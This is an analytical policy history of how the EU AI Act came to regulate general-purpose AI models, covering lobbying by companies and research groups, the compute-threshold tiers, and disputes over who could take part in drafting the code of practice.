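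The most visible outside intervention that spring was *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* (2023), a policy brief by Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues from the AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute, Mozilla, the AI company Hugging Face and Yale. The Mozilla Foundation counted 57 institutional and individual signatories. *Five considerations* mainly opposed the Council's exemption for developers who excluded all high-risk uses in their instructions. It compared such a disclaimer to online privacy notices, which companies publish and few users understand, and predicted that it would pass all liability to customers who could not inspect the model.

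Parliament's text agreed with the brief's main point that developers had duties from the design stage onwards and that no disclaimer released them. But the brief cannot have been the source of that idea, because it mentions reports that Parliament was already considering duties for the original developers. However, Gebru and colleagues recommended the Council's broad definition of general purpose AI, while Parliament built its duties around the narrower foundation model. They also warned that benchmarks could turn evaluation into "a superficial checkbox exercise", while Parliament wanted European authorities to develop guidance on benchmarking. The brief may have made it harder for members to retreat, but that is an inference from its timing.

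FLI's influence can also only be inferred. Several duties in its 2022 articles, such as registration, have counterparts in Article 28b, but, as with the Council's French text, most of these also resemble the Commission's own requirements for high-risk systems. The foundation model category probably did not come from FLI. Gstrein and colleagues note that FLI's paper for the trilogues recommended treating foundation models and generative AI as kinds of general purpose AI, whereas Parliament had separated them. There is less evidence of influence by The Future Society, which shared the aim of regulating developers directly but cannot be linked to any distinctive wording in Article 28b.

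The lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, had to agree on the reasons for the article with the other political groups, and the recitals set out those reasons. In recital 60g, the European Parliament pointed to downstream companies' lack of control over a model's development and "the consequent power imbalance". FLI, ALLAI, the signatories of the April brief and Voss's office had all made this argument, so the recital is weak evidence of any one party's influence.

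### OpenAI's requests

Three OpenAI employees first met Commission officials in Brussels to discuss the Act in June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), a Time magazine article published six days after the plenary vote, describes the meeting using documents that the Commission released under freedom of information rules. According to the Commission's record, the employees worried that the law would treat general purpose systems as high-risk. An unnamed Commission source told Time that they did not explain what good regulation would look like.

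In September 2022 OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page white paper with more specific requests. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," the company wrote, though it accepted that customers could use the model for high-risk purposes. It described its precautions as "industry-leading". Perrigo's account makes it possible to compare OpenAI's main requests with the text that Parliament adopted.

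| OpenAI's request, September 2022 | Parliament's text, June 2023 |
|---|---|
| Do not treat general purpose systems as high-risk by default | Foundation models are not high-risk as such, but have their own duties |
| Drop an amendment making AI high-risk if its output could pass for authentic human work | The amendment is absent |
| Exempt minor uses in employment and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions | An exemption covers systems without a material effect on decisions |
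| Allow quick safety updates without a lengthy new assessment | A recital covers security updates, unless they amount to a "substantial modification" |

Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights said of OpenAI, "They got what they asked for." Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another digital rights group, summarized OpenAI's white paper as "trust us to self-regulate". OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its overview and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

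The adopted text closely matches OpenAI's documented requests. However, OpenAI had addressed its white paper to the Commission and the Council, and the documents do not show how the requests reached Parliament. Google and Microsoft had also opposed high-risk status for general purpose AI, so it is difficult to credit the result to OpenAI. Article 28b also regulated OpenAI directly, imposing copyright and data duties that the company had not sought in the white paper. A spokesperson told Time that OpenAI supported the late introduction of foundation models as a separate category. Yet in May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told reporters that he had "a lot" of criticisms of the law and that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply. He soon withdrew the warning.

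### The objection that the Act should regulate uses

Software companies had argued since 2022 that rules for general-purpose AI would contradict the Act's design. BSA, the trade association, pointed out that the Commission, in its impact assessment, had considered and rejected a law covering all AI and had chosen to regulate defined high-risk situations.

Besides the practical problem that a developer cannot foresee every use, the objection concerns the cost and consistency of regulating models. A legislator who regulates a use can compare the harm it might do with the cost of preventing it. Screening job applicants can deprive people of work, while writing poems seldom hurts anyone. A rule for the underlying model applies before anyone has chosen between these uses, so its costs also fall on the harmless ones. It can also treat similar products differently. If two hiring programs make the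 same mistakes, there seems to be little reason to impose extra rules on one because its maker started from a foundation model.

Gebru and colleagues replied that some risks exist in a model regardless of its use. Researchers had shown that such models can memorize and reproduce phone numbers, addresses and medical documents, and can produce hate speech against minorities. A customer who adapts the model inherits these faults and often cannot fix them. They argued that the number of possible uses strengthened the case for early regulation, because no authority could list them all in advance.

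Parliament kept the rules on uses of AI. Zenner describes a recruitment system built on GPT-4 that a European city buys to process job applications. OpenAI would have the duties in Article 28b. The firm that sells the system would still have to meet all the high-risk requirements, the city would have to assess the effect on fundamental rights, and a rejected applicant could demand an explanation. The Council of the EU later said that its own article on general purpose AI and Parliament's Article 28b both aimed to distribute responsibilities more fairly.

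This is a good answer to the claim that a risk-based law cannot regulate models. If a fault originates in the model and only its developer can correct it, a duty on the developer addresses the risk. Article 28b is harder to defend on proportionality. The Act is meant to apply stricter rules to greater risks, but the article imposed nearly the same duties on every foundation model, from a start-up's small model to GPT-4. The extra duties for generative models depended on the type of output, which is a poor guide to how much harm a model can do. Zenner, who defended regulating models, accepted this criticism, and the negotiators addressed it later in 2023 by dividing the models into tiers.

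## The negotiations over tiers and the final deal, June 2023 to May 2024

The trilogues on the AI Act began in June 2023, straight after Parliament's vote. The Council wanted to leave the rules for general-purpose AI to a later implementing act, while Parliament's Article 28b would impose duties on every foundation model immediately, regardless of size. The negotiators held five main meetings before reaching a provisional agreement on 9 December, according to Wang's undergraduate thesis at Peking University, *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (2025).

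The negotiators settled on tiers, with light duties for most models and heavier ones for the most capable. They needed a way to decide which models belonged in the upper tier, and companies and policy groups disagreed about what to measure. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy almost ended the discussion by rejecting binding rules for foundation models.

### The Future of Life Institute's trilogue paper

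FLI opposed separate classes. In July, Brakel and Uuk asked the negotiators to keep the duties in Article 28b but extend them to all general purpose AI systems. They feared that companies would arrange their business to avoid the stricter class. By their reading, GPT-4 was a foundation model because other firms built on it, whereas Claude, which Anthropic then offered only as a finished product, was not. A provider could therefore escape the extra duties by temporarily barring European firms from building on its system.

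This loophole was probably smaller than they thought, because Article 28b also covered models that a provider sold as standalone products.

FLI also wanted to restore the "know your customer" checks that Parliament had dropped in the spring. A provider would ask each business customer how it planned to use the system, check later whether the customer had kept to that plan, and cut off access if necessary. Brakel and Uuk pointed out that Microsoft had already proposed such checks for sensitive uses. Their most demanding request was for outside assessment, in which a notified body would examine the provider's documentation and quality management, and accredited auditors would test for dangerous capabilities and possible use as a weapon. The provider could not release the system without their certificate.

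FLI proposed that the AI Office be an independent agency. Developers would tell it about planned releases, and vetted researchers would get access to advanced models. FLI wanted these measures in the law itself because an implementing act would mean further delay.

These duties would have been the same for a start-up as for OpenAI. Brakel and Uuk considered that acceptable because the original developers were "almost exclusively large multinational companies" that could absorb the cost. Two small European developers soon made their argument harder to defend.

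### The Future Society's blueprint

On 27 September, The Future Society published a different plan, *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023). It identified seven challenges that arise mostly in general-purpose and generative AI, including generalisation, concentration of power and misuse. Another of the six groups, Interface (then called Stiftung Neue Verantwortung), had already mapped unreliability, misuse and systemic risks in *Governing General Purpose AI*. The Future Society's blueprint added a way to distribute legal duties according to how severe the challenges were for each kind of product.

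It had three tiers.

| Tier | Providers, September 2023 | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI systems | More than 400 | The smallest subset |
| Type-I GPAI models | About 14 | A larger subset |
| Type-II GPAI models, the cutting edge | About 10 | The full set |

Six of the companies with Type-I models also had Type-II models, so the two upper tiers together covered only about 18 companies.

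The lowest tier covered systems, which are products built on a model, and the upper two covered models. The Future Society complained that most definitions did not distinguish between generative AI, foundation models and GPAI. A law that also failed to distinguish them would treat a firm that sells a writing assistant built on GPT-4 much like OpenAI, which trained GPT-4, so several hundred firms would have duties designed for about ten.

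The blueprint distinguished Type-I from Type-II models by the generality of their capabilities, meaning the range of tasks they could perform. The Future Society held that generality was quite a good predictor of a model's risk. Because generality is difficult to measure directly, the blueprint approximated it by the amount of computation used in training. A company has this figure in its own records and can predict it because computation is a major part of a model's cost, so a developer would know before training began which duties to expect. The Future Society treated the measure as provisional and wanted regulators to update it until they had something better.

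The blueprint proposed more requirements for higher tiers, and only Type-II providers would have to meet them all. It also included measures for enforcement, open-source models, combinations of several models and the division of responsibility along the supply chain.

FLI and The Future Society gave the negotiators opposite advice on classes within a few months of each other, although both wanted binding duties on developers. The Future Society's advice better addressed the complaint that Article 28b burdened small developers as heavily as large ones.

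Some of its elements had been proposed before. In its April draft, Parliament had asked the AI Office to keep a record of very large training runs, and Kai Zenner had listed training computation among the possible signs of a "systemic" foundation model. Microsoft also proposed a computation threshold in recommendations it updated on 13 October. According to Wang, the company wanted to separate "advanced foundation models" from the rest and accepted stricter requirements for them. On 17 October, the Spanish presidency of the Council proposed a category of highly capable foundation models with their own duties.

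The blueprint came out three weeks before the Spanish proposal and could have influenced it. No published document connects the two, and by then the negotiators could have taken the idea of a computation threshold from at least three other sources.

### Google's case against measuring computation

Google objected to the emerging compromise in an October non-paper (an unofficial discussion document), *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023). The company repeated its 2022 position that the Act should regulate general-purpose AI only in high-risk applications, and added that neither a model's size nor its popularity predicts its level of risk.

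Google then went through the proposed measures one by one. It argued that more computation goes with better performance only as long as the model's architecture, training method and data stay the same, and developers change these constantly. It cited LLaMA and Mistral 7B, small models that performed surprisingly well, and models that learn from the outputs of larger ones. It also argued that a threshold would put two models trained with the same number of FLOP in the same tier, even if one developer checked its data for bias and kept testing the model for safety while the other did neither.

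Google thought the number of users was no better as a measure of risk. Nobody knows the number until after release, millions of people may use a model for trivial tasks, and a few users in a critical sector may do great damage with one. Google also considered the amount of training data a poor measure of risk.

Google preferred to test what a model can do, and compared this to crash-testing a car rather than inspecting the production line. If the negotiators insisted on an extra tier, Google wanted models placed in it according to their performance on such tests.

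The objections to a computation threshold are largely correct. Computation measures what goes into a model rather than what the model can do, and a fixed threshold becomes outdated as training methods improve. But Google also admitted that suitable benchmarks were "not commonly established or defined" and that capability is not the same as risk. A law that relied on such benchmarks in 2023 would have had no working definition of the models it covered. The warning that a threshold would miss small but dangerous models also fits poorly with the rest of the non-paper, which asked for fewer binding duties on models of every size.

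Google also limited the crash-test comparison. It accepted risk assessment, for example through red-teaming (adversarial testing) by the company's own staff, but called mandatory external testing before and after release unworkable. It argued that companies should disclose how they test but not what they find, because the results could reveal trade secrets or help attackers.

Google wanted the Commission to draw up a code of practice for developers of the most advanced models "in collaboration with industry and AI experts". The Act would state a general objective and leave the methods of risk assessment, the choice of models and the precautions to voluntary codes or similar forums. Wang reads the non-paper as a rejection of any regulation of GPAI providers, even in tiers, but this reading overlooks the fallback of a code of practice. The final text of the Act also has a code of practice.

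### The November crisis

European businesses had increasingly opposed Article 28b since the summer. At the end of June, more than 150 executives signed an open letter warning that the article would impose disproportionate costs and liability on companies, however they used the models. Mistral AI, a French developer of language models, and Aleph Alpha, its German counterpart, came to represent this opposition, but until then they had played almost no part in the debate. Mistral had existed only since April. Aleph Alpha was older, but its founder, Jonas Andrulis, had said before June that the company did no lobbying.

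Citing the watchdog LobbyControl, Wang reports that Aleph Alpha met members of the German government at least 12 times from June to November 2023, including once with Chancellor Olaf Scholz. In August Andrulis was a guest at a cabinet meeting. Mistral met the Commission's digital department in July and members of Parliament in October, and President Emmanuel Macron invited it to a dinner. Cédric O, a Mistral shareholder and former French secretary of state for digital affairs, handled the company's public affairs. He had supported stronger regulation of AI while in office, but in October he told the news site Sifted that the AI Act could kill Mistral.

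Both firms wanted the Act to regulate applications, not the underlying models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, also opposed a duty to disclose training data and said that regulators should look only at the most powerful models. The firms' nationality strengthened these arguments. A Commission briefing for a meeting with Mistral, which Wang quotes, put the American share of foundation models at 73% and the Chinese share at 15%, and called dependence on foreign companies a risk.

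On 9 November France, Germany and Italy told the Council's telecommunications working party that they opposed any mandatory rules for foundation models. At least four governments representing more than 35% of the EU's population can block a law in the Council. These three represent almost half of the population, so they needed only one more government to join them.

They set out their alternative in a joint paper, which the press obtained about ten days later. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that the governments did not want to introduce untested norms and instead proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct." Developers would publish model cards, short documents with information about a model. Although the proposal called self-regulation mandatory, Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported that there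 would be no sanctions at first. The EU would create them only if companies systematically broke the codes, and only after an analysis of the failures and an impact assessment.

The governments' reasoning was close to Google's. According to TechInformed, they argued in their paper that the risks lie in how people apply AI systems, not in the underlying technology. An official in Parliament told Euractiv that the paper was "a declaration of war".

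Supporters of binding rules responded publicly. A group of AI experts sent the German government an open letter on 28 November, and others wrote opinion articles. The researcher Gary Marcus and FLI's president, Max Tegmark, were among those who campaigned to keep foundation models in the Act. It is unclear whether the campaign changed any government's position. Parliament had its own reasons to resist, since it had voted for Article 28b by a large majority and no law could pass without its consent.

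### The agreement and the adopted text

While the dispute was still going on, a compromise draft of 20 November included the model cards from the three-country paper and introduced the first numerical threshold. A model would count as "high-impact" if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP. In the last trilogue, in early December, the negotiators lowered the figure to 10^25. The lower threshold covered more models, so the change went against the companies that wanted fewer in scope. Verfassungsblog's *Examining the EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) cites an estimate of about 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, so the November figure would have left out even the best-known model of the time. Wang, who mistakes FLOP for a speed per second, instead treats the change as a further concession to industry because nearly every model still fell below the threshold.

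The negotiators also replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model". Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act* reports that the Commission had to confirm at a press conference on the deal that the second term included the first. The stricter duties now depended on "systemic" risk rather than the "high" risk of particular uses, a change central to Kutterer's *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (2024).

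The member states' ambassadors approved the text on 2 February 2024, although some observers had thought the three governments might still block the law. The formal votes followed that spring.

| | The Future Society, September 2023 | Parliament, June 2023 | Google, October 2023 | Final Act, Articles 51–56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers | Generative AI systems, Type-I models, Type-II models | One for all foundation models, with additions for generative ones | Preferably none; at most one for the most capable models | All GPAI models; models with systemic risk |
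| Test for the top tier | Generality, approximated by training computation | None | Performance in evaluations | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP; or a Commission decision |
| Duties below the top tier | A subset of the requirements | Risk mitigation, data governance, documentation, registration and others | Only for high-risk applications | Documentation, information for customers, copyright policy, summary of training content |
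| Duties in the top tier | The full set | The same as for other foundation models | Set through voluntary codes | Also evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity |
| Role of a code | Not part of the tier scheme | None for these duties | Defines the models covered, the tests and the precautions | Shows how to meet duties laid down in the law |

The final Act met only some of FLI's July requests. It has no "know your customer" checks, no mandatory certification by outside auditors and no single class of models. The AI Office became part of the Commission, although FLI and Parliament had wanted an independent agency. As FLI had asked, providers cannot escape their duties by excluding high-risk uses in their instructions, and the duties are in the law itself. Parliament had taken both positions before FLI's paper appeared.

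### Did the researchers or the companies win?

On one reading, the policy researchers' design prevailed. The Act separates models from the systems built on them, reserves the heaviest duties for a small top tier, and uses training computation as a stand-in for capability until better measures exist. All three features are in The Future Society's blueprint. The top tiers are also similar in size. The Future Society counted about ten companies in its top tier in 2023, and two years later an estimate put 11 above the legal threshold.

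This suggests influence but does not establish it. Microsoft had also asked for a computation threshold, and Parliament had already separated models from systems. Tiers were also the obvious compromise between Parliament, which wanted duties for all foundation models, and governments that wanted none. The blueprint's middle category, models that are general but not at the frontier, did not survive as a separate tier. The Future Society most likely helped by giving negotiators a worked-out scheme, with numbers of affected companies, when they were looking for one. That would be a real contribution, but it would not mean that the organization wrote Articles 51 to 55.

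The opposite reading is that industry turned binding duties into a code. Google had asked for a code of practice in October, the three governments had asked for codes of conduct in November, and Article 56 provides for a code of practice. The article also gives providers a better position in the drafting than civil society, an imbalance that Verfassungsblog criticized. The EU already had a code of practice on disinformation, so neither Google nor the governments invented the instrument, but the Council's and Parliament's positions contained nothing comparable for the developers of these models.

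Even so, the code in the Act has a much smaller role than the one Google proposed. Google's code would have set out which models were covered and what their developers had to do. Under the Act, the threshold and the duties are set in law, the Commission can impose fines, and it can write the detailed rules itself if the code fails. The three governments had wanted to start without sanctions. The binding duties for models with systemic risk therefore stayed in the Act, and only the explanation of how to meet them moved to the code.

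Industry gained most on models below the threshold. Article 28b would have required their developers to find and reduce foreseeable risks. Verfassungsblog observed that under the final Act they have no duty to mitigate any risks, including discrimination and unreliable output. The negotiators removed these duties rather than moving them into a code. They also exempted models released under an open licence from the documentation duties, which Parliament had refused to do. Tiering, which The Future Society had defended as proportionate, also helped produce this part of the outcome, because a scheme that concentrates duties on ten companies is easier for everyone else to accept, including companies that would rather have no duties.

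The size of this concession depended on how fast models grew. The ICFG (now the Centre for Future Generations) estimated in 2024 that AI companies were increasing their computing budgets more than fourfold each year. At that rate, the computation used for leading models would grow tenfold in about 20 months, and a threshold that only one or two models exceeded in 2023 would soon cover many more.

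### Why smaller European firms moved governments

Large American companies had lobbied intensely but achieved little in Parliament. Wang counts 67 recorded lobbying meetings on the Act in March 2023, more than in any other month. The American Chamber of Commerce had seven of these meetings with members of Parliament, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had four each. Three months later, Parliament adopted stricter rules than the Council's. Mistral and Aleph Alpha were far smaller and had hardly any lobbying experience, but three governments took up their position within six months.

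Wang tests three possible explanations against the documents. The evidence does not support one of them, that the European firms made different arguments or used different methods. Both groups met officials privately, used the press, and warned that strict rules would harm Europe's competitiveness. Both also hinted at dire consequences, as when Sam Altman spoke of leaving Europe and Cédric O spoke of the death of his company.

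The second explanation is that officials found the European firms' technical information more credible. This seems unlikely on technical substance, because Google and OpenAI supplied far more detail. Wang suggests that the European firms were credible for a political reason, as representatives of European technology and rivals of the American companies. French and German ministers did repeat the firms' arguments, but Wang acknowledges that this evidence is indirect, because the documents do not show whom officials believed or why.

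Wang finds the best support for the third explanation, privileged access. Mistral and Aleph Alpha could speak directly to ministers and heads of government at home, and those governments could then act in the Council. The meetings began in June and the governments' position hardened in the autumn, which fits this explanation.

The records do not establish that this access was "exclusive", as Wang calls it. Wang found only one documented approach by a large American firm to national politicians in this period, when Google invited French members of parliament and officials to a lunch. National governments disclose such contacts far less consistently than the European Parliament does, so other meetings may have gone undisclosed. Corporate Europe Observatory, one of Wang's sources, argued in 2024 that the start-ups and the large technology companies had worked together. If so, the two campaigns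 were not separate enough to compare in this way.

The thesis also overstates how much better the smaller firms did. They persuaded their governments, but the governments did not get their way on binding rules. The Act requires every provider, including open-source developers, to publish a summary of its training content, although Mensch had opposed such disclosure. Microsoft got a computation threshold, and Google got a code of practice, though a weaker one than it wanted. Mistral and Aleph Alpha's advantage in December 2023 was that their models were small enough to fall below the threshold.

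## Who could take part in drafting the code, and on what terms

Article 56 of the AI Act allowed nine months for drafting the code of practice but did not specify who would write the text or who could speak to the writers. The AI Office decided both in the summer of 2024.

### Working groups, drafts and comments

At the end of July 2024 the AI Office opened a public consultation on the code and invited applications to join the drafting by 25 August. The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) describes a plenary of all accepted participants, which would meet only online. It had four working groups, and participants could join as many as they liked:

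- Working Group 1 dealt with transparency and copyright;
- Working Group 2 dealt with identifying and assessing systemic risks;
- Working Group 3 dealt with reducing those risks, including through cybersecurity;
- Working Group 4 dealt with risk management inside the companies, including incident reporting.

Three of the four groups therefore worked on rules for the few providers whose models pose systemic risk.

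The 13 chairs wrote the code, and participants commented on it. In each round the chairs circulated a draft, discussed it with the working groups and accepted written comments for about two weeks before revising it. The call does not provide for a vote. It states only that the final code should reflect the submissions "as far as possible" while implementing the law convincingly, so the chairs had wide discretion over which comments to use.

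The opening plenary took place on 30 September. The chairs drew on almost 430 consultation submissions for the first draft, which the Commission published on 14 November. According to the Commission's announcement, which IEU Monitoring (2024) reproduces, each working group would meet on one day of the following week, and written comments were due by 28 November. The second draft followed in December and the third on 11 March 2025. The AI Office had planned to present the final version in April, but it did not appear until July.

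Published participant counts differ, partly because they count different things. The European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) reports nearly 1,000 attendees at the opening, and its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) says that over 1,000 stakeholders contributed. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation with the German watchdog LobbyControl, reports over 1,000 applicants and says that the AI Office approved nearly 400 organizations. These figures are compatible, because academics and other experts took part as individuals and an organization could presumably send several people. A figure of 1,400 stakeholders also circulates, but it does not appear in the Commission's announcements of the opening, the first draft or the final code.

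Far fewer participants commented in writing. Mateus Carvalho, who was researching the drafting process, asked the Commission for its documents in December 2025. His correspondence on the website AsktheEU includes approximate numbers of feedback forms.

| Draft | Date | General feedback forms | Extra forms for Working Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14 November 2024 | 354 | – |
| Second | December 2024 | 229 | 150 |
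| Third | 11 March 2025 | 158 | 107 |

The number of general forms fell by more than half. Some comments may have moved to the working group forms after the first draft, but the number of forms for Working Group 2 also fell by more than a quarter from the second draft to the third. This fits smaller organizations' complaint that they could not keep up, although some may have submitted joint comments or lost interest.

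### Participants, providers and chairs

The AI Office set different eligibility rules for different types of applicant. Companies needed existing or planned operations in the EU. Civil society and rightsholder organizations needed an establishment there, a "legitimate interest" in the code, and evidence that they represented the people it would affect. In its call, the office advised organizations that represented only themselves to work through a larger body. Academics, independent experts and "related organisations with relevant expertise" needed only a record of work on at least one of the code's topics, and could be based anywhere.

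This last category suited policy research groups, which seldom have members to represent but can easily show publications on risk management. The category also opened the process to groups outside Europe. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, and RAND, an American research institute, both took part. A small digital rights group without members had more difficulty qualifying, unless it too applied as an expert organization.

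Providers had the same rights as other participants, and the AI Office also invited them to workshops where they could discuss each draft directly with the chairs. To take part, a company had to assess whether it met the Act's definition of a GPAI provider and supply evidence. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) set the first meeting for 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft came out. The chairs would lead the discussion with questions, some based on the providers' consultation replies. The meeting followed the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The AI Office promised high-level minutes to everyone in the plenary.

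Becoming a chair gave an outsider the most influence over the text. The AI Office selected the chairs from academics and independent experts who had applied, judging them on their expertise, independence and ability to run such a process. The chairs were unpaid, had to declare their interests, and could have no financial or other interest that might affect their impartiality.

Nine of the 13 chairs were responsible for safety and security. Most of the affiliations below come from *The EU Code of Practice*, an August 2025 talk in which Siméon Campos, the founder of SaferAI, introduced them (Campos, 2025).

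| Working group | Chair | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2, risk assessment | Matthias Samwald, a professor in Austria | Marta Ziosi, of the AI Governance Initiative at Oxford; Alexander Zacherl, an early member of the UK's AI Safety Institute |
| 3, risk mitigation | Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist | Daniel Privitera, who worked on AI risk management in Germany; Nitarshan Rajkumar, a co-founder of the UK institute |
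| 4, internal governance | Marietje Schaake, a technology policy fellow at Stanford | Markus Anderljung, of the research organization GovAI; Anka Reuel, a doctoral student at Stanford |

None of these affiliations is with the Future of Life Institute, The Future Society, SaferAI, Interface, the Centre for Future Generations or Pour Demain. But several of the nine came from the same field. GovAI and the Oxford initiative study how to govern advanced AI, as The Future Society and SaferAI do. The AI Office had made such appointments likely by devoting three working groups to systemic risk and requiring expertise in their topics.

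Papers from safety-focused groups reached people who already knew the technical debate, so a proposal on how to set a risk threshold needed little introduction. A press freedom group probably first had to explain why unreliable information belonged among the systemic risks at all. The safety groups' advantage came from shared expertise. It is not evidence that they met privately with the chairs, who had to weigh everyone's submissions.

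### What the watchdogs found

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published their investigation on 30 April 2025, drawing on interviews with participants and lobby papers they had collected. The papers mostly concern particular clauses of the code, so the findings on access depend mainly on the interviews. Some interviewees remained anonymous, while others spoke under their own names. The European Writers' Council's *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) confirms that two of its representatives were among the named interviewees.

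Corporate Europe Observatory reported that the AI Office invited 15 American companies to the provider workshops, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. They made up nearly half of the invited providers, so there must have been slightly more than 30 in total. The French developer Mistral AI was also invited. About 350 other organizations had no access to the workshops, and sources told the watchdogs that they had not received the promised minutes.

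Some minutes do exist. Carvalho's correspondence mentions minutes of about five workshops, without specifying which, and Campos counts more than ten workshops with providers, so the AI Office may have kept minutes of only some of them. Even complete minutes would have helped other participants little if they arrived too late for anyone to answer the companies' arguments.

The plenary and working group meetings left little room for discussion. Participants submitted questions in advance through Slido, an online polling tool, and voted for the ones they wanted answered. The AI Office normally took the ten most popular, but sources said it sometimes avoided controversial ones. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a group that defends freedom of expression, said there was no chat and participants could react to speakers only with emojis. The Commission had announced that a "balanced set" of participants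 would be able to speak, but they had to request a speaking slot before the AI Office had shared the document they would be speaking about.

Participants also found it hard to organize among themselves. Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council, asked for a full list of individual participants but did not get one. She wrote down the names she saw on her screen and looked them up afterwards to find possible allies.

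Deadlines were short and sometimes unpredictable. The third draft arrived nearly a month late and without notice. Large companies could assign a team to it, but many civil society organizations relied on one or two people for the entire process. The writers' council complained to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, about a "rushed procedure".

Civil society groups had long asked for a workshop of their own. They got one only after the third draft, and van der Geest recalled the organizers telling them that only minor changes were still possible.

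Not all of this shows favouritism. An online meeting of several hundred people needs some way to select questions, and the Act set the nine-month deadline. The difference in workshops is harder to excuse. The AI Office held a series of meetings with about 30 companies, so it could also have held small meetings with rights groups or authors while the text could still be changed.

### The replies

In *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, Kroet quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, who told Euronews that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels". This is not accurate, because although all participants could use the plenary, the working groups and the feedback forms, the AI Office's own call reserved the workshops for providers.

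The Commission could have offered a better defence. Article 56 gives providers the leading role, and the code is voluntary, so it would have achieved little if no provider had been willing to sign it. The chairs had good reason to meet companies to learn what they could carry out in practice, but that does not explain the missing minutes or why civil society had to wait so long for a workshop.

Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission in a private meeting in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Providers did make up less than a tenth of the approved organizations. But the plenary did not vote, so numbers mattered less than the chance to argue with the drafters.

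The safety-focused groups had differing views of the process. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain told the watchdogs that it "could be seen as a compromise", because the AI Office had included civil society, which the Act did not require, and had given providers direct access. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute was more critical. Speaking about the Commission's general approach rather than the workshops, he said it was trying to be friendly to business but was "disproportionately benefiting Big Tech".

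Campos defended the process most strongly. He called it "highly expert-driven" and thought this was important to its success, since few people understand the most advanced models and even fewer know how to manage their risks. He mentioned the workshops as a way to take the developers' views into account. On this view, nearly everything the watchdogs saw as a barrier to democratic participation was a reasonable way to write a technical document.

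Campos's argument for favouring expertise works well for questions such as how to test a model for dangerous capabilities or protect it from theft, which a poll of a thousand participants would not answer. It works less well for deciding which risks companies must address. Whether large-scale discrimination should rank with cyberattacks is partly a political judgment, and expertise in testing models does not settle it. Campos also has a stake in this, because his organization specializes in the kind of expertise he wants the process to favour.

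Independent opinion fell between these positions. *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), a comment from the British think tank Chatham House, calls the process transparent and inclusive but notes complaints that its speed and the technical knowledge it required kept people out. It recommends a public report on the drafting that would consider which meetings should be open and how to keep a consultation from becoming overcrowded. *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, from the human rights group WITNESS, is more critical. It objects to a "closed-doors process conducted with industry" and asks the Commission to involve civil society and academics in future updates.

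### The contractors and the complaint to the Ombudsman

The AI Office also hired outside help. Under an existing framework contract it gave the work to the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. An earlier report had stated that Wavestone had no GPAI providers among its clients. Corporate Europe Observatory found commercial ties between all three contractors and such companies:

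- Microsoft had selected Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its Copilot assistant, and gave it a partner award at the end of 2024, while the drafting was under way. Wavestone also worked with Google Cloud and was a partner of Amazon's cloud business.
- The consulting firm Accenture, which describes itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia, had bought Intellera in April 2024.
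- CEPS had Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members. Members paid €15,000 to €30,000 a year and could comment on its research priorities.

How much these ties matter depends on what the contractors did. The European AI Office had described their role as logistical and administrative, "such as consolidating inputs". People who dealt with them said that they managed contacts with participants, collected questions for meetings, and reviewed or summarized written comments. The work on comments is the most sensitive of these tasks, because a chair with several hundred forms to read per draft might depend on a summary, which could leave out an inconvenient point. The watchdogs presented no example of this.

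Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management at the University of Vaasa in Finland, told the watchdogs that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest and that the Commission has wide discretion in choosing consultants. But he saw a possible political problem, and thought it important to know whether the contractors had declared their ties and whether the Commission had checked them. Wavestone declined to describe its tasks, citing customer privacy. Intellera, CEPS and the Commission did not reply before publication.

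On 4 June 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl planned to take the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. According to Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, the groups argued in their complaint that Wavestone and Intellera had a direct commercial interest in rules on GPAI and that the Commission should have rejected them. The tender specifications excluded bidders with conflicting interests that could harm their work. In a 2020 case, the Ombudsman had warned against giving policy-related contracts to firms with a stake in the market concerned. The two groups also said that the Commission had not responded to their follow-up questions, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

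No outcome of the complaint appears to be public. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* lists three ongoing inquiries into AI, none of which concerns the contractors. One of them, on the transparency of AI standards, also began with a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory.

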